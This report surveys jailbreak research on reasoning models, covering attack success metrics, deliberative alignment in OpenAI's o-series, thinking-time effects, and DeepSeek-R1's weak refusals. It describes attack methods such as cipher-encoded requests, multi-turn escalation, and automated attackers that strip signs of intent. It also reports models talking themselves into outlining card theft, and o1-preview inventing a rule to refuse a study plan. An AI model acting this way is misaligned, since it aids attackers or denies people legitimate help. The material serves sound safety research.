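# Jailbreak susceptibility of reasoning models: why better safety alignment does not remove misuse risk

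## Jailbreaks, reasoning models and how misuse risk is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer tried to block, such as working instructions for a biological weapon or code for breaking into a company's network. Developers have trained models to get better at refusing, and many leading models now turn down nearly all harmful requests that a user states openly. But jailbreaks still work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers systems released up to October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, meaning one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

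Safety alignment means training a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It is only one safeguard against misuse. A company can also run classifiers (separate, usually smaller models that block inputs or outputs they classify as harmful), monitor accounts, and limit who gets access.

### Where refusals come from

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers a question, whereas an ordinary chat model starts answering straight away. These steps let the reasoning model break a hard problem into parts and keep track of its progress. Some companies show the chain of thought to users and others hide it.

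Developers train both kinds of model to refuse harmful requests in two stages, late in the training process. In the first stage, supervised learning, the developer collects harmful and harmless requests, pairs each with a good response, and trains the model to reproduce the responses. For a reasoning model, each response includes a chain of thought as well as an answer. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

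The two stages produce a tendency. Neither is designed to delete the knowledge that a harmful answer would draw on, and the tendency can depend heavily on how a request looks. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from their own company, OpenAI. They asked its reasoning model o3 twice for the same technical details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the first request, which read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which was a little blunter about the purpose.

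For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the second stage rewards. The older training graded whether the model refused when it should. The newer method gives each response a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is *h* × *s*, so a seriously dangerous answer earns zero however useful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the operational detail can still score well. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. The model trained with the newer method did better on ambiguous requests and about equally well on openly malicious ones, and its remaining failures were less severe.

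A developer who calls a model "safer" may mean that it refuses plainly worded harmful requests, that it keeps refusing when an attacker reads the refusal and tries a different approach, or that its answers do less harm when it does give them. People often conflate these meanings, but a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

Anthropic, for instance, reported that its Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses at a high rate to harmful requests made in a single message, with among the lowest rates of over-refusal (declining harmless requests) of any recent model. This is a real achievement, but it concerns plain requests, and a model that refuses those can still be vulnerable to attacks. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. One of them, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, had a failure rate of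 0.6% without a particular kind of attack and 96.5% with it.

Reasoning seems to help on average, and the three safest models in that comparison were all reasoning models. But smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were among the weakest, and did worse than the models they were built from. General ability also adds little resistance. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation (R² = 0.097) between models' scores on a difficult science test and their robustness in a public attack competition. It attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into defences. That work can help. The expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart.

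### Attack success rate

Most published numbers about jailbreaks are attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. In a common version the tester takes a set of requests, allows up to *K* responses to each, and counts a request as broken if the judge flags at least one of them:

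attack success rate = requests with at least one response judged harmful ÷ all requests tested

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate measures the fraction of goals reached, not the fraction of attacks that worked. A tester can therefore raise it by allowing more tries, without improving the attack.

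The choice of judge can affect measured jailbreak success rates more than the choice of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the responses in three ways. An attack that relied on translation into little-spoken languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but in 4 of the 150 (2.7%) when a language model graded how specific and convincing the responses were. When the researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but does not help an attacker.

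The judges differ in more than strictness, so adjusting for strictness would not reconcile their scores. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, passed 62.7% of the translation cases but scored an attack based on fiction at zero. The language-model judge had scored that attack at 37.3%.

Even a judge with a known accuracy can distort a comparison between two models. The measured rate is the share of all answers the judge flags as harmful, including harmless ones it flags by mistake. Suppose two models both give harmful answers to half of all requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues use the judge's rates of correct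 and mistaken flags to show how equally safe models can look quite different.

Testers of reasoning models must also decide whether a harmful chain of thought counts when the final answer is harmless. Li and colleagues counted it, and took the majority vote of nine runs of their judge. A tester who looked only at final answers would count fewer of the same responses as harmful.

A high score on a jailbreak test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous if the test's requests are not clearly harmful. Chu and colleagues built a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests from companies' usage policies, including a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the set without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set's ten requests on political activities and found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were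 borderline and two clearly did not violate it.

The number of tries causes the most trouble, because papers often leave it unclear. Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for an attack that varies a model's sampling settings, against 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the new attack's result came from choosing among 392 responses per request, while the older method had only one. If each try has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time.

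A test may consist of one message and one reply (a single turn), or it may run over many turns, during which an attacker can build up to the harmful part. The two kinds of test can produce different results for the same model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Anthropic models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests.

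### What repetition does to a small failure rate

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can bring a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model gives a harmful answer on 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10% after 100 attempts, about 63% after 1,000 (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>), and above 99% after 5,000. A program can send 5,000 requests automatically.

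Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording and without any attack, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. When they sent each request once, none of the three judges classed any answer as harmful. When they sent each request 100 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to the language-model judge. The researchers' informal reading put the figure at about 42%. The refusal-phrase judge put it at 100%, partly because some of the output was incoherent. Current models are much better defended than Llama 2, but the result shows why a single refusal is weak evidence that a model is safe. The researchers suggest that alignment may suppress harmful answers only with some probability.

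The formula is still a simplification, partly because *p* differs between requests and an average hides this. If every request has a 0.1% chance of success per try, 1,000 tries at each will succeed on about 63% of them. If one request in a hundred has a 10% chance and the others have none, the average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries at each will succeed on only 1%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modeled this variation in success chance across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where a small α means that many requests have a success chance close to zero. This is much slower than the exponential decline that a single *p* implies. With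 α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share to about 40% of its previous value.

They checked the method on two small models with three attacks. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12.04 points. Those estimates were too low because a request that fails on all 100 tries gets a *p* of zero, though its true chance of success may be one in 500. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that was weaker than another on the first try was stronger by the fifteenth.

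Independence fails because both sides react. An attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. The company can notice a run of suspicious requests and close the account or repair the weakness, so the thousandth attempt never happens. The 63% is best read as a warning about small percentages, since the true figure against a real attacker could be well above or below it.

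### From success rate to misuse risk

None of this yet measures harm. Misuse risk is the expected harm from people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, and one can write it as a product:

misuse risk = number of attempts × success rate per attempt × harm per success

The success rate here has to be per attempt. If a published rate already covers up to 100 tries per request, multiplying it by the number of attempts counts the repetition twice.

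Safety alignment acts mainly on the middle factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The number of attempts depends on how many people have access, how much it costs to automate them, and whether the help is worth the effort. Harm per success depends on what the answer enables. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because the information may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use it. The risk depends on the capability gain, which is how much further a jailbroken model takes an attacker than tools already available. An answer that anyone could find with a search engine adds little, even if it clearly breaks the model's rules.

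For a while, one reassuring argument was that a jailbreak might make the model's answer worse, which would reduce the harm from each success. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by making models refuse mathematics and biology questions with checkable answers, jailbreaking them, and comparing their accuracy with that of the same models before the refusals were added. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy. Others got past the refusals nearly every time but cut accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%.

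This tax is smaller for more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Anthropic's models and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%, and while jailbroken it still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every set. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task, in which the model had to act as an agent, performance fell by 40%, so the tax may persist for complicated work. The researchers nonetheless advise developers not to count on it when arguing that a model is safe to release.

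Meanwhile, the answers that jailbreaks do not degrade have become more useful. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. According to the second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), three leading developers put stronger safeguards on new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

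The factors can push risk in opposite directions. Suppose a company replaces a model with one that is ten times harder to jailbreak. The new model is also more popular and easier to automate, so attempts triple, and its help is five times as useful to an attacker.

| Invented figures | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Success rate per attempt | 10% | 1% |
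| Harm per success (old model = 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Successful jailbreaks fall from 1,000 a year to 300, but expected harm rises by 50%. Everything the company says about its better refusals would still be true. If attempts had instead only doubled and the help had become three times as valuable, expected harm would have fallen by 40%.

The table simplifies real cases, because the factors affect each other. For example, a model that is hard to jailbreak may deter casual attackers but not determined ones. One universal jailbreak can make a thousand later attempts almost certain to succeed, which is why some testers now measure how much effort it takes to find one. An average harm per success also hides the difference between a thousand scam emails and one engineered pathogen, which severity scores for individual jailbreaks are meant to capture. Nobody has good public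 figures for all three factors at once. Still, for each of the nine cases that follow, which run from late 2024 to December 2026, we can ask what happened to the other two factors when a developer made a reasoning model better at refusing or put new safeguards around it, and whether the improvement was large enough to outweigh any increase in them.

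## OpenAI's o-series: teaching a model to reason about its safety rules

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024 and presented the model's reasoning as a safety feature as well as a way to get better answers. A model that reasons before it answers can work out what the user wants, recall the safety rule that applies, and check its answer against that rule. If this works, models should become safer as they become more capable.

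Reasoning before answering can help a model resist jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request so that it no longer looks like the requests a model learned to refuse. A model that answers straight away has to respond to the disguised version, while a reasoning model can first restate the request in plain words and recognize that it is harmful. In an example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police cannot trace. o1 decodes the message in its chain of thought, notes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the relevant policy and refuses.

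### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI got this behavior with a training method it calls deliberative alignment. Earlier methods also began with written rules, but developers used the rules only to decide which example responses were good. The model saw the examples and had to infer the rules, much as someone might try to learn traffic law by watching which drivers get fined. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules:

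1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
2. It collects requests and sorts them by safety category. It puts the policy for that category in front of each request and has the model write a chain of thought and an answer. With the policy in view, the model can cite it in its reasoning.
3. A judge model, which also sees the policy, scores these responses, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones.
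4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, which is the request, the reasoning that cites the policy, and the answer. The model now has to recall the policy from memory.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses and the judge scores them, again with the policy in view.

Deleting the policy text is the important step. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out that the alternative, showing the model all the rules with every request, is slow, and that the model may still miss the relevant one.

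The method is easy to scale up because models generate the reasoning and answers used for training, so nobody has to write them by hand. Models also grade this data. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi thought the method worked well for ordinary content rules but objected to it as a main strategy for aligning more capable models, because training could amplify any mistake in the initial setup. A narrower worry about misuse is that the judge can enforce only what the policy covers.

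### How o1 compared with GPT-4o

OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier chat model, and used an automated grader to score their responses. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison was the first substantial evidence for the method.

| Share of responses | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to standard harmful requests | 1% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers to harder harmful requests | 28.7% | 8% |
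| Unsafe answers in toxic conversations from real users | 5.5% | 2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful | 7.6% | 6% |
| Unsafe answers to requests with images | 1% | 4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests with images | 52% | 4% |

A developer can always reduce harmful answers by making a model refuse more requests. It is harder to reduce them while also refusing fewer harmless requests. On text, o1 gave fewer harmful answers and refused slightly fewer harmless requests. With images, it refused far fewer harmless requests but gave unsafe answers a little more often.

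OpenAI also tested o1 and GPT-4o on four sets of known jailbreaks, one of which came from real ChatGPT use. o1 did much better, especially on StrongREJECT, an academic set. The StrongREJECT score counts only the most damaging tenth of the jailbreaks for each request, so resisting weak ones doesn't raise a model's score.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. Most of these jailbreaks were also designed for models that do not reason about their rules, and thezvi warned that new ones would follow. New jailbreaks did follow, including attacks that use long reasoning to weaken refusals.

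The difference between o1 and GPT-4o was smaller when people attacked them live. OpenAI had expert testers talk to both models at once without knowing which was which. In conversations where at least one model said something unsafe, the testers rated o1 as safer 60% of the time and GPT-4o 28%. Then Gray Swan, a company that hosts jailbreaking contests, let its players attack o1. About 6% of their attempts to get violent or self-harm text from o1 succeeded, compared with roughly 3.5% for GPT-4o. For malicious code, the rates were 5% for o1 and 6% for GPT-4o.

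Although o1 was harder to jailbreak with known methods, OpenAI's review of the contest results found that it gave longer and more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals, so more of its answers were severe enough to count. In the misuse formula, this is an increase in harm per success. OpenAI also rated o1 as a "medium" risk for chemical and biological weapons, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered this risk limited, since such experts already know a lot.

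Reasoning about rules can also lead a model to refuse too much. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, and found 91 in which the model had apparently invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one example, a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application, and the model classified this as a form of cheating and refused.

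### Thinking for longer

If reasoning helps a model apply its rules, letting it reason for longer should help more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI on o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied how long the models reasoned and did not train them against the attacks.

The researchers' cleanest tests used arithmetic. They told the model to ignore everything inside a marked block of text, and let an attacker fill the block with anything that might make the model give a wrong answer, such as 42. One attack filled it with many examples of the wrong behavior. In another, a second language model used each failure to revise its attack, trying again up to 25 times. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate tended toward zero as the model's thinking time grew. The same happened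 in most tests where the attacker planted instructions on a web page.

In some cases, attacks succeeded more often when the model did a little thinking than when it did almost none. The researchers believe this is because the model could not follow the attacker's instructions with so little thinking.

Results on harmful requests were more mixed. Resistance to 35 known jailbreaks, applied to 60 requests, rose almost steadily with thinking time. Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at the other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

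These figures imply that the success rate per attempt fell from about 9% to about 4%. This improvement needed no new training, but an attacker can cancel it by making about twice as many attempts.

The automated attacker did even better. When the researchers gave it a harmful goal and let it choose the wording, it succeeded within a few tries at every level of thinking. Usually, one of its first steps was to remove the signs of bad intent. For example, it turned a question about hiding suicide plans from crisis helplines into a request for an educational comparison of online privacy tools.

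Zaremba and colleagues do not count this as a failure of robustness. The new request did not clearly break OpenAI's policy, so the model was right to answer it, and the grader marked the answer as harmful only because it was relevant to the original goal. This seems fair to the model but is less reassuring about misuse, because the attacker still gets the information. How much that matters depends on how much more the answer helps the attacker do. A general comparison of privacy tools probably adds little to a web search, but a better reply to a more technical question could add a lot.

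Attackers can also interfere with thinking time directly. The researchers found a prompt that made o1-mini think less and become easier to attack, though o1-preview resisted it better. At every setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in a typical case. In those cases, the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. More thinking therefore helps on average, but a model can produce a long chain of thought without using it to reason about the rules.

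### Smaller models and visible reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users and showed them only a summary. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when attackers can read the chain of thought. They tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, at reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

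When the researchers looked only at final answers, they confirmed much of what OpenAI had found. In a test where models were supposed to ignore instructions planted in a document, QwQ-32B did so about 35% of the time with the least thinking and 75% with the most. Most of the models also got better at protecting a secret in their instructions when they thought longer. But more thinking made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it thought.

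Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning helps less with harmful requests because they are often ambiguous. In the tests where longer reasoning did help, the prompt stated exactly what the model must not do. The same was true of OpenAI's arithmetic tests.

When the researchers instead checked whether the chain of thought contained anything unsafe, more thinking made the results worse on all three tests. For harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%. A longer chain of thought is more likely to contain something harmful because each extra token is another chance to write it. But the risk per token may fall close to zero once a model has settled on refusing, so this explains why the scores fell better than it explains how far.

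Whether unsafe reasoning matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants instructions in a document usually wants to change the model's final output, and gains little from unsafe text that appears only in the reasoning. But if the attacker wants dangerous instructions, they can copy them from the chain of thought even when the final answer is a refusal. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, because nobody else can hide the reasoning from them.

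Hiding the chain of thought helps only partly. In a public contest, players got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hiding it also doesn't prevent a model from taking harmful actions while it is still reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated the use of outside software tools during reasoning and found that one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as it reasoned for longer. They did not test a commercial model with real access to tools.

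*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra thinking adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. The paper suggests this is because a model can apply its rules to an attack more easily when parts of the attack resemble its training data. If so, thinking time cannot replace safety training, but a small amount of training on attacks could make thinking more effective.

### What the training leaves behind

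In April 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang studied what goes wrong after deliberative alignment. They used seven reasoning models as teachers and six small chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as students. The teachers wrote reasoning that applied safety policies to requests, and the students trained on it. The requests came from *STAR-1* (2025), an open project that adapts OpenAI's method and pairs about 41,000 requests with written policies.

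The training helped. An automated attacker that could revise its prompt over eight rounds succeeded against one student, Llama 3.2 1B, 88% of the time before the training and 68% after. Against the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, its success rate fell from 68% to 18%. Each comparison uses the same model before and after training, so these results are better evidence for the method than the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o.

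The remaining failures were inconsistent. When a student answered the same harmful request eight times, more than half of its answers were often safe, even if it had failed on that request before. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore compared each trained student with its original version. They measured how much the two models' next-token predictions differed and how similar their internal activations were at the end of a response. Although the trained student had learned to reason about the policy, it was closer to the original model on both measures when it gave an unsafe answer.

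They then used this to choose among eight responses from the student model. A program picked the one whose activations looked least like the original model's. This reduced attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of harmful requests, and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. The method also lowered scores by roughly 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test before reinforcement learning, and by slightly less after it.

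The similarity between the unsafe answers and the original model does not prove that the original model caused them. The student models were small and learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's model learned from its own. The numbers therefore probably do not apply to the o-series, but the inconsistency might, since it fits the evidence that alignment makes harmful answers less likely but still possible.

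Choosing between answers in this way barely helped ordinary chat models that had not learned to reason about safety. Pathmanathan and Huang take this as a sign that teaching a model to reason may itself create some of the inconsistency.

### One message or a whole conversation

The most direct recent evidence that reasoning helps comes from Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single messages and an average of about 466 attacks within longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. One of the models, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, lets customers turn reasoning on or off.

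| Attack success rate | Single turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Turning reasoning on cut Grok's multi-turn rate by 44.83 percentage points, or about half. A customer who turns reasoning off to save time or money may not realize that this also affects safety. Even with reasoning on, Grok had the third-highest multi-turn rate of the 15.

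GPT-5.4 refused nearly all single-message attacks, but attacks over longer conversations succeeded nine times as often, so a single-turn score can be misleading. Multi-turn attacks succeeded only about 12% of the time against its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, so the most capable model in the family was also the most vulnerable to them.

The two tests used different attacks, so the gap does not measure the effect of extra turns alone. All three Amazon models did worse on single messages than in longer conversations. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and custom instructions that a finished product might add. Still, the results show that a single-turn score cannot be used to predict how well a model will resist attacks in a conversation.

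### Rules and the facts they depend on

An attacker can change their story over the course of a conversation. When the model refuses, it often reveals why, and the attacker can then give a better reason for the request or divide the task into parts that each look harmless. If the model accepts the new story, it may apply its rules correctly and still help with something harmful.

Suppose a rule allows a model to help test the security of a computer system only if the owner has agreed. The model can recall the rule and reason about it without a mistake, but it usually has only the user's word that the owner agreed. It can catch careless liars by questioning them, noticing contradictions and rejecting implausible stories, and more thinking may make it better at all of these.

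It cannot catch a liar who sends exactly what an honest professional would send. If everything the model sees is the same, the probability that it helps is also the same:

P(help | attacker's message) = P(help | identical message from a professional)

If 990 professionals and 10 attackers send the same message, a model that always helps will help all 10 attackers, and one that always refuses will turn away 990 people with a legitimate need. A model that helps half the time will, on average, help 5 attackers and 495 professionals. Thinking for longer can change how often the model helps, but it cannot make the model help one group at a higher rate than the other.

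Zaremba and colleagues compare a safety policy to the law and the model to a judge, and argue that judges do better with more time to think. They add that extra time does not fix gaps in the law. A court can also call witnesses and demand documents, while a model often has only the word of one person, who may be lying, as the attackers did in the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code. To tell such a person from an honest user, a company needs information from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity or the account's history.

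## DeepSeek-R1 and similar models: refusals weakened by training in mathematics and code

OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules as part of teaching it to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave safety a much smaller role when it trained DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. R1 did about as well as o1 on a hard mathematics test (79.8% against 79.2%), and other developers soon trained their own open reasoning models, often with no safety training at all. R1 is now long outdated, and DeepSeek has released stronger models such as V4-Pro, but researchers have studied R1 and its relatives closely, partly because anyone can read their chains of thought. Their results show how reasoning training affects a model's refusals when developers don't work to preserve them.

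### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, an experiment that applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Training rewarded the model for correct final answers, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning in the right format. The reward did not depend on what someone might do with an answer. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

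R1 itself went through more stages, including two rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded safe answers only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, using a scoring model it had trained on 106,000 requests with responses labeled safe or unsafe. It kept this part short because it found that longer training against such scoring models could teach R1 to exploit their flaws.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning, that it had produced with R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models, so they were never trained with the safety reward.

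### An outside assessment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared R1 and its 70-billion-parameter distilled version, R1-70B, with the ordinary chat models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same base model as R1, and DeepSeek made R1-70B from Llama 3.3. They also tested o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. GPT-4o judged whether each response was safe.

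| Share of safe responses | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| 500 attempts to misuse a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| 200 orders to deceive a simulated phishing victim | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
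| 810 jailbreak prompts | 17.9% | 25.4% | 15.4% | 26.1% | 43.4% |

The safety gap between R1 and o3-mini is large, and over-refusal explains little of it. Of 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, o3-mini fully or partly refused 7.2% and R1 4.0%. Zhou and colleagues could not see how OpenAI protects o3-mini, so filters outside the model may account for some of the gap. Still, o3-mini is also a reasoning model, so learning to reason does not by itself make a model as unsafe as R1.

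Comparing Llama 3.3 with R1-70B is more useful for finding the cause, because R1-70B was made from Llama 3.3. R1-70B did worse on all four sets of plain harmful requests, with the biggest drop on those involving the code tool, yet it resisted slightly more jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues saw cases where a reasoning model identified the hazard in a disguised request in its reasoning and then gave a fairly safe answer. Distillation therefore seems to have made Llama less likely to refuse plain harmful requests while giving it a new, unreliable way to detect disguised ones.

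R1 and V3 were trained separately after the base model, so the comparison between them is less controlled. R1 did better than V3 on the broad set of policy violations but much worse on cybersecurity. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a wider study of R1's reasoning, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and described R1's harmful responses as unsurprising given its lack of extensive safety training.

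### Unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer

R1 shows its chain of thought to the user. Zhou and colleagues judged its safety separately and found it less safe than the final answer on every dataset they checked. On the code tool tests, for instance, 49.6% of R1's final answers were safe, but only 38.9% of its chains of thought were.

Two patterns were common in the models' reasoning. In the worse one, the model works out how to do what the user asked, realizes at the end that it is illegal, and refuses, but the user can still read the method in the reasoning. In the other, the model notices the problem early and mentions some general, related information while looking for a safer way to help. A judge may mark both chains of thought as unsafe, but the second gives an attacker much less help.

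DeepSeek found the same gap in its own tests. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 scored 58.0% for safety when the judge saw only its final answers and 35.0% when the judge also saw its reasoning. Some of these failures were minor. For example, R1 did badly on copyright because it would write out the lyrics of famous songs.

### What DeepSeek's own filter did

When DeepSeek runs R1 as a service, it supplements the model's refusals with a filter. A program checks each user message against a keyword list. If a keyword matches, the program sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3, which reviews it against written safety standards. The service can then withdraw the answer. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 of its own questions, first as written and then combined with jailbreak prompts from a collection of 2,232.

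| Share of unsafe answers | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI o1, as sold | 9.0% | 12.1% |

With the filter, R1 looks safer on jailbreak prompts than on plain questions, but only because the service rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts. The test includes no harmless requests written in a similar style, so it doesn't measure how many legitimate users such a filter would turn away. The filter is part of DeepSeek's service, so anyone who downloads R1 gets the unfiltered version in the second row. *DeepSeek-R1* advises developers to add a similar filter, and most might, but an attacker has no reason to.

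DeepSeek found R1 far easier to jailbreak than V3, while Zhou and colleagues found it slightly harder. They used different attacks, and the scoring probably contributed to the disagreement too. DeepSeek counted an answer as safe if it was relevant and warned about the ethical risks, and V3 gave this kind of answer to more than half of the jailbreak prompts. A judge who checked for anything useful to an attacker might have failed many of those answers. R1 without a filter is clearly easy to jailbreak, but these results don't establish that it is easier to jailbreak than V3.

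### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

Fine-tuning an ordinary chat model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals, and the usual explanation is that the model forgets them. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models often still recognize that a request is harmful, but then reason their way to answering it.

In one of Yong and Bach's examples, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model writes that this is a serious crime and that it should be careful. It then suggests that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though the user said nothing about security work, and outlines the theft. In other chains of thought, the model assumes that the request is for a story, that it is educational, that answering might do some good, or that the user lives in a country where the act is legal.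 People put the same excuses into jailbreak prompts, but here the model supplies them, so Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking.

One study tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including two distilled from R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and a model from Nvidia. Developers had trained them on mathematics, science or code, using supervised learning, reinforcement learning or both. Each model received 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak. Attack success rates were between 60% and 95%, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from.

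The scoring makes these rates look somewhat worse than they are. GPT-5 graded each final answer from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful, including a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. But in a closer analysis of self-jailbreaking in one model, s1.1-7B, about 90% of the answers scored 3, which means an accurate outline with some specific details.

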